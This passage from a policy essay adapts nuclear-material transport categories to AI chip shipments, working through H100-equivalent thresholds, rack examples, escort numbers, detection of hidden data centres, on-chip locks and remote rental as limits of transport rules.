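where n₁ is the number of chips of the first type and r₁ is the value of one such chip. The load is Category I if E/130 is at least 1. If not, it is Category II if E/32 is at least 1, and Category III if E/16 is. This is simpler than the nuclear formulas, in which every material has its own thresholds.

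Suppose a truck carries 64 H100s, 16 chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation and four from its newer Rubin generation. The Blackwell speeds come from Wccftech's table, and the Rubin speeds come from Nvidia's specifications.

| Chip | Number | 8-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | H100-equivalents each | H100-equivalents in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 64 | 1,979 | 1 | 64 |
| Blackwell | 16 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 40 |
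| Rubin | 4 | 17,500 | 8.8 | 35 |
| Whole load | 84 | | | About 140 |

The sum for Category I is 140/130 ≈ 1.08, so the truck is Category I, although each of the three groups alone would be Category II. The four Rubin chips, which might fit on a single circuit board, account for a quarter of the total.

This result depends on how one reads MIRI's draft, which defines an H100-equivalent as 989 trillion operations a second at 16 bits "or" a TPP of 15,824. The two are equivalent for an H100, but a Rubin chip is more than four times as fast at 8 bits as at 16. Measured at 16 bits, it equals about four H100s instead of nearly nine, the load falls to about 121 H100-equivalents, and the truck is only Category II. The trial table uses TPP at 8 bits because its floors are also based on that measure. A real rule would have to specify one measure.

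The table also leaves out memory. MIRI's memory limit would be easy to add. A second sum would total the shipment's memory in gigabytes, and the stricter of the two results would decide the category. This would mostly affect chips such as the H200, which have far more memory than is usual for their speed.

### One rack

Data centres increasingly buy accelerators as whole racks, cabinets in which dozens of chips work as one machine. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin chips, is now in full production. Nvidia puts its speed at 1.26 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at 8 bits:

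1.26 × 10¹⁸ / 1.979 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 637 H100-equivalents

That is nearly five times the Category I floor. At 50 percent utilization, one rack would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 18 days. The slower 16-bit figure still gives about 291 H100-equivalents, more than twice the floor.

The speed of the previous generation is less clear. Nvidia lists 720 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 8 bits for its GB200 rack, which has 72 Blackwell chips. Manufacturers often advertise a "sparse" speed, which is double the normal, "dense" speed because the chip skips certain zeros. MIRI's definition counts only the dense speed. Wccftech gives a dense speed of 5 × 10¹⁵ for each Blackwell chip, or 360 × 10¹⁵ for a rack, which suggests that the 720 is sparse. But Nvidia labels the same 720 figure "without sparsity" for the GB300, a later rack with an improved version of the chip. A Blackwell rack is therefore worth about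 182 or about 364 H100-equivalents, and either figure puts it in Category I.

So the lower categories would hardly apply to current hardware sold by the rack. A delivery of Rubin chips would reach Category III at two chips, Category II at four and Category I at 15. According to Nvidia, a planned Japanese data centre will have 27,500 Rubin chips, the equivalent of about 380 racks. Each of those racks would be Category I cargo even if it travelled alone on a truck.

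### Changing the limit

The floors are directly proportional to the training limit, so a limit ten times higher makes each of them ten times higher.

| Training limit | Category I floor | Category II floor | Category III floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 130 | 32 | 16 |
| 10²⁵ operations | 1,300 | 320 | 160 |
| 10²⁶ operations | 13,000 | 3,200 | 1,600 |

Higher limits are easy to defend. MIRI notes that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations by 2025, starting with GPT-4, so a run of 10²⁴ is not in itself evidence of an impending catastrophe. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* reports that several governments set the thresholds in their own AI rules at around 10²⁶. Those thresholds don't prohibit anything, but they determine which developers have extra duties, such as assessing risks, and so suggest where governments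 have so far thought special attention should begin.

With a limit of 10²⁶, the Vera Rubin rack drops from Category I to below Category III, because its 637 H100-equivalents would take about five years to complete the run. A Category I load would take 21 racks. Each rack weighs more than a tonne, so the load would probably need more than one truck, though a large cargo aircraft might carry it all. With the middle limit, 10²⁵, the Category I minimum is 1,300 H100-equivalents, close to the 1,700 H100s a year that a buyer could have imported without a licence under the abandoned American diffusion rule.

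The other inputs matter less. A run of 30 days instead of 90 raises the Category I floor to about 390, and utilization of 35 percent raises it to about 186. Moving the training limit from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ raises the floor a hundredfold, so most of the argument over a table like this would be about how much training is dangerous.

Even a limit that everyone accepted would soon be out of date. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slow end, a Category I floor of 130 chips would have to fall to about 43 after one year and 14 after two to keep the same models out of reach. At the fast end, it would have to fall to about two within a year. Starting from 10²⁶ would only delay the problem, since the limit would have to fall to 10²⁴ after a little over four years at the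 slow rate, or about 14 months at the fast one.

MIRI's draft would restrict research on more efficient training to slow this. It would also let the head of the technical body change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel revise the limits regularly, using tests of what models can do with a given amount of computation. A chip table would need some such way to update its thresholds. The masses in the nuclear table have stayed the same since 1980, but a chip threshold may need to fall every year, and a treaty annex that takes a decade to amend could not keep up.

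### Measures for each category

The measures below adapt the nuclear ones to accelerators and, like the categories, are illustrative. Loads below Category III would get only prudent commercial care.

| Measure | Category III | Category II | Category I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Receiver gets the arrival time and serial numbers in advance | Same, and exporting government gets 14 days' notice | Same, and transit states get notice too |
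| Carrier | Named in the shipping papers | Approved by the exporting government; no repacking or change of carrier without permission | Same, with background checks on drivers and warehouse staff |
| Tracking | Scan at each handover | Continuous tracking of the vehicle | Same, with a staffed control centre that can call the police |
| Escort | None | None, but two people in the vehicle | Separate escort vehicle in contact with the police |
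| Receipt | Receiver confirms serial numbers within a week | Within two days | On arrival, before an independent witness who later sees a random sample switched on |
| Assurance | Receiver promises in writing not to pass the chips on without permission | Same, with confirmation from its government | Governments of the destination and transit states promise to protect the load and report any loss |

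The 14-day notice period comes from MIRI's draft, though the draft requires notice of every transfer, however small. Escorts appear only in Category I, as in the nuclear convention. The table requires one escort vehicle and doesn't require the escorts to be armed. American rules require seven armed escorts for weapons-usable uranium, but that would be hard to justify for chips, which harm nobody until someone has installed them and run them for weeks.

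The rows on carriers and receipt are stricter than the nuclear rules because, in the smuggling cases, the chips mostly disappeared through repacking, false recipients or onward shipment after delivery. A ban on unapproved repacking would give an honest warehouse worker a reason to question an order to put servers into unmarked boxes. The random sample is meant to expose dummy servers.

The rows also need two ways of counting. Tracking and escorts should depend on the load in one vehicle or convoy, because they are meant to stop robberies. Notice, approval of carriers, receipt and assurances should depend on everything sent to the same receiver within 90 days, because a dishonest buyer gets the whole order however many trucks deliver it. If a company orders 160 H100s and has them delivered in eight loads of 20 over a month, each truck is Category III and needs no escort, but the whole order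 is Category I, so the governments on the route must give their assurances before the first truck leaves.

Under a chain of custody, the carrier would be responsible for the chips until the receiver confirmed their serial numbers, and the receiver would be responsible from then on. If a crate arrived with two servers missing, the record would show who had to explain the loss, and the weekly or two-day deadline for confirming receipt would limit how long it could go unnoticed.

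## Where the nuclear model fits chips and where it does not

The nuclear rules make assumptions about the cargo and the people who might take it, and only some of these hold for chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI argue for treating chips like nuclear material, writing that locating the world's AI chips would probably require "a seriousness similar to nuclear materials". Stolen chips are hard to find because they look like any other computer equipment from a distance. Scher and Thiergart would therefore rather track each chip from the factory than search for secret data centres afterwards.

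The chip supply chain is concentrated enough that governments could attach transport conditions to nearly every cargo at its starting point, much as members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group attach conditions to exports. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that turns them into accelerators. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. Chips are also easier to count than plutonium, because each chip has a serial number, while plutonium powder has to be weighed and sampled.

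Control over chips weakens as they move down the supply chain. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe a trade with a handful of large distributors and many small resellers around the world. Under American rules, Nvidia and the server makers aren't liable for what a reseller does with the chips unless they know it intends to divert them, though they aren't allowed to deliberately avoid finding out. Unlike a shipper of reactor fuel, who knows which reactor it is for, a shipper of chips may know only the next warehouse. A nuclear-style rule would therefore have to require the final user's name before the chips leave.

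### Thieves, buyers and governments

Nuclear transport rules assume that the receiver and its government want to prevent the cargo from being diverted. In the known chip smuggling cases, the buyer or someone working for the buyer diverted the chips. Scher and Thiergart plan for an even stronger opponent, a state that spends billions of dollars to get around an agreement, and escorts can't protect chips from a government that is also their recipient.

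A government that wanted chips for a banned project would sign any assurance required to get them, so its assurance is worth very little. Americans visiting foreign nuclear sites found that even governments with no such plans often fall short of their assurances.

Assurances could still help when a company diverts chips without its government's involvement. The American smuggling prosecutions are against individuals and companies, not the governments of the countries the chips passed through. If one of those governments had promised to protect the cargo and report any loss, it would have had a reason to inspect the forwarder's warehouse, and the United States could have cited the promise if it did nothing. The benefit is modest, but a letter between governments takes little effort.

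Safeguards are the better counterpart where the government itself might be involved. MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, takes this approach. Its article on chip use would require states to accept continuous on-site verification of the chips in declared facilities. If inspectors couldn't establish what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off, and inspectors or approved devices would keep checking that they stayed off. The draft cites the IAEA's more than 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities as a precedent.

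Avellar and Grunewald suggest a cheaper check, the random return request. An official picks serial numbers at random from a registry and tells the owner to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. The short deadline makes it hard to fetch a chip back from another country in time. If a buyer has diverted a share d of its chips, the chance that n requests catch at least one missing chip is roughly:

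1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

If a buyer has diverted a tenth of its chips, 22 requests give a 90 percent chance of catching it, whether it bought one thousand chips or one hundred thousand. If it has diverted half, four requests give about a 94 percent chance. The burden on honest owners would be small, because data centres already replace failed chips. One American supercomputing centre with 1,056 controlled chips replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year.

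But the method needs a registry that doesn't exist yet, and embassy staff who can recognize a fake or a swapped serial number. Nobody has used it to enforce export controls.

Safeguards can fail too. In the 1980s the IAEA concentrated on routine inspections of facilities and missed Iraq's secret weapons programme. It later began to judge each state on a wider range of information. Chip inspectors who only counted chips at declared data centres could repeat the mistake. They could also be deceived at the sites they do visit. In the New York case, prosecutors allege that one defendant posed as a law firm's assistant while inspectors looked at dummy servers. Even so, safeguards, unlike transport security, target the buyers and governments most likely to divert chips.

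### A threshold that falls

The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends mostly on physics, but a chip threshold would have to keep falling as algorithms improve.

Koopmanschap and Barten examine which controls would stop working first as this happens. They divide enforcement into three tasks:

- keeping monitored data centres from breaking the rules
- bringing every new chip under monitoring
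- finding the chips that are already hidden

They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, because smaller data centres are harder to tell from ordinary buildings and there are more buildings to check. Monitoring known data centres is more robust, since inspectors can watch each chip and, as a last resort, cut the power. Tracking new chips is also robust, because it covers each chip regardless of how many are needed for a violation.

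Koopmanschap and Barten mention transport only in passing. They say that acquiring chips outside the agreement, "for example during transport", gets easier when a violation requires fewer of them, but they see no particular threshold at which tracking stops working. That seems right, because tracking costs about the same per chip at any threshold. It is less true of guards, because a lower threshold means more loads to guard. They also leave out legal and commercial obstacles, which may matter more than technical ones for transport rules.

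Their result still gives some support to protecting chips in transit. If nobody can find a small hidden cluster, chips that disappear in transit are probably gone for good, so preventing the loss is worth more than it would be if police could expect to recover them.

A chip threshold could be out of date within a year. Nuclear thresholds also become outdated, but more slowly. The 20 percent line for uranium made more sense when few people needed HALEU by the tonne, and it took decades to become controversial. Old chips lose value, unlike plutonium, which stays usable for thousands of years. But better algorithms partly offset that loss, because they let a thief train a more capable model on the same chips.

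A chip scheme could keep the idea of categories, but governments would have to accept new numbers that they hadn't individually ratified. Countries that sell or buy a lot of chips may find that hard to agree to.

### How many escorts

Koopmanschap and Barten put the number of frontier AI chips in the world at 20.2 million, using data from the research group Epoch AI. Under the trial table, a load needs an escort if it is in Category I, which starts at 130 H100-equivalents with a training limit of 10²⁴ operations and at 13,000 with a limit of 10²⁶. The most escorted loads those chips could have made is therefore:

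20,200,000 / 130 ≈ 155,000

20,200,000 / 13,000 ≈ 1,550

These are upper limits because they assume that every load is exactly at the threshold. Larger loads would mean fewer trips, and smaller ones would need no escort. The table below shows how the figures change with load size.

| H100-equivalents in each load | Loads for 20.2 million | Escorted with a limit of 10²⁴ | Escorted with a limit of 10²⁶ |
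|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | About 155,000 | All | None |
| 1,000 | About 20,200 | All | None |
| 6,370 (ten Vera Rubin racks) | About 3,200 | All | None |
| 13,000 | About 1,550 | All | All |

The estimate is rough. It counts each chip as one H100-equivalent, which is too low for the newest chips, and assumes one trip per chip, although many go from the chip plant to a server factory and then to a data centre. The 20.2 million also built up over several years. If a third of them moved in one year, the lower limit would require up to about 52,000 escorted loads, or around 140 a day.

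Finding enough trained crews, and police who can respond along every route, would probably be harder than paying for escorts. At 2025 prices, 130 H100s cost about $4 million, so an escort costing $20,000 (an invented figure) would add half a percent. Finding these people would also get harder each year. If the threshold fell by a factor of three, the upper limit would rise from 155,000 loads to about 470,000.

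With the higher limit, the rule would apply mainly to convoys and large cargo aircraft, and a shipper could avoid escorts by sending 20 Vera Rubin racks at a time instead of 21. A limit of 10²⁵ falls in between and would mean at most about 15,500 escorted loads for the whole stock.

Escorts therefore look practical only if governments set a fairly high training limit, in which case escorts would cover few shipments. Notice, serial numbers and confirmation of receipt scale much better because software can largely automate them.

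### Finding stolen chips

Border guards can search for smuggled plutonium with radiation detectors, though highly enriched uranium gives off much less radiation and is easier to shield. Chips give off no radiation, so these detectors can't find them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, lists this difference among the recognized limits of comparing computing power to uranium.

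A chip in use does draw power and produce heat. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. The difference is in the cooling:

- At 10,000 H100-equivalents, a data centre needs cooling towers or large water-cooled plant, which look out of place on a building of that size.
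- At 1,000, it can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels.
- At 100, it fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

The 10,000 figure comes from one open-source study, whose software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide the building. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden data centres of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

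A stolen load at the lower Category I threshold of 130 chips could thus run in little more than a shipping container, and satellites could not help find it. A load at the higher threshold of 13,000 chips would be just large enough for satellites to spot if the thieves kept it in one place and didn't disguise it.

Police would have more time to find stolen chips than stolen plutonium. The IAEA estimates that someone with everything else ready could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days. Thieves with 130 H100s would need about 90 days to finish the banned training run, and they would have to keep the power on and several people quiet throughout. One of those people might talk, or connecting the chips to the internet might reveal their location.

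Careful thieves would keep the chips offline to avoid location checks. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that these checks would generate leads and raise smugglers' costs. It also warns that the checks' shortcomings have received too little attention, and recommends physical inspections to follow up the leads.

Guarding each truck may also do little good while many other chips are unaccounted for. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. That equals about 7,700 loads at the lower threshold. Many of these chips may belong to ordinary companies that don't publish what they own, so the number doesn't measure theft. But until governments know where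 these chips are, someone who wants 130 for a secret project may have easier ways to get them than robbing a truck.

### Locked until delivery

Chips have one advantage that plutonium lacks, which is that a manufacturer could in principle make them useless to a thief. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into each chip. Each block controls something the chip needs in order to work, and it operates as follows:

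1. When someone switches the chip on, the block's usage allowance is zero. It generates a random number and sends it to the authority that issues licences.
2. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
3. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance.
4. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. When none is left, the block stops its part of the chip.

To use a stolen chip, a thief would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie calculates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of the area of an H100. The lock doesn't need an internet connection, because someone can deliver the licence on a storage device, as Al Ramiah and colleagues point out for similar schemes.

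The authority could withhold the chips' first licence until the receiver had confirmed their serial numbers, so chips stolen in transit would not run. This is a good argument for putting locked chips in a lower category, just as a state may lower highly enriched fuel by one category while it is strongly radioactive. A locked Category I load would then travel as Category II and need no escort vehicle, which would remove most of the volume problem.

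The comparison with irradiated fuel is also a reason for caution. The IAEA now tells states to think carefully before relying on radiation to stop thieves, and a lock is less predictable than radiation, which declines slowly and at a known rate. The lock could fail overnight on every chip of the same design if someone found a flaw or stole the signing key. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches to limit the damage. A sensible rule would allow the lower category only after independent testing, and withdraw it as soon as anyone showed how to break the lock.

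Petrie's main goal is to prevent the unauthorized use of more than 10,000 chips. Opening chips one by one to alter their circuits may be infeasible for that many but worthwhile for 130. The lock therefore suits the higher Category I threshold better than the lower one.

A lock that opens once, on delivery, would also do nothing about a buyer who diverts the chips afterwards. Repeated licences would address this, because the authority could refuse to renew them. Under the remote enforcement proposed in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a counterparty could withhold approval from a diverted batch until the chips slowed down or stopped. But repeated licences would also let whoever held the keys shut down another country's data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes this objection as political rather than technical, and expects many states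 to find such power unacceptable. They might accept a lock that applies only to delivery, since the exporter would have no control over the chips once they were running.

No such lock is ready in 2026. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates embedded off-switches as needing research and development, its grade for plausible ideas with no working prototype. It cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and another four years before enough chips in use have them. A delivery lock wouldn't need the extra four years, because each new chip would benefit on its first trip. If development began in early 2027, the first locked shipments might leave between mid-2028 and early 2031.

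Simpler versions could come sooner. One proposal would use software and security hardware already on the chip to cut its speed to 1 percent of normal when a licence expires. Intel has sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock. However, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) finds "severe, unsolved hardware security challenges" in on-chip controls and doubts that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips are robust. If a flaw were found later, the only remedy might be to replace the chips, possibly millions of them.

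On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies a chip's identity and location. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far, about 0.5 percent of the 20.2 million. Nothing in the announcement suggests that the tool can lock a chip, so it gives no reason to lower a shipment's category.

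### Use from a distance

Using plutonium requires having it, but a company can rent an AI chip over the internet and use it from another continent without the chip ever moving. Rules on trucks, escorts or shipment notices cannot prevent this. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department gave this way of avoiding its restrictions as the reason for its remote-access rule of November 2026.

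When chips are rented, their owner can identify the customer, keep records and cut off access. Thieves and smugglers avoid these controls by taking the hardware. Stricter rules on renting might make theft and smuggling more attractive, because customers whom data centres turned away would need their own chips. Remote use therefore limits what transport rules can achieve, but it is not a reason to go without them.

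Finished models are harder to control, because anyone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can copy them and run the model elsewhere, often on far fewer chips than training took. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* notes that released weights have no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware. Protecting chips in transit can make it harder to train a model secretly, but it can't recall one that is already public.

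### Element by element

The table sorts the main parts of the nuclear model by how well they would work for chip shipments. It assumes that governments have already agreed on a limit to AI training.

| Part of the nuclear model | Result | For chips |
|---|---|---|
| Graded approach | Transfers unchanged | Larger loads get stricter measures |
| Advance notice and confirmation of receipt | Transfers unchanged | Serial numbers make both easier |
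| Background checks and secrecy about routes | Transfers unchanged | Insiders are a risk for both cargoes |
| Category thresholds | Needs altering | Count processing speed, and revise the numbers at least yearly |
| Adding up a load | Needs altering | Also add up separate deliveries to one buyer |
| Responsibility at each handover | Needs altering | Follow the chips through resellers to the final user |
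| Assurances between governments | Needs altering | Back them with inspections or return requests at the destination |
| Escorts for Category I | Needs altering | Practical only with a high training limit, and useful only against robbers |
| Lower category for irradiated fuel | Needs altering | A tested lock could take the place of radiation, but none is ready |
| Trust in the receiver | Fails | The buyer is often the one who diverts the chips |
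| Thresholds fixed in a treaty annex | Fails | Better algorithms would make them obsolete before states could amend them |
| Searching for lost material by its radiation | Fails | Chips emit none, and satellites may miss small data centres |
| Preventing use by preventing possession | Fails | Customers can rent chips remotely, and anyone can copy released models |
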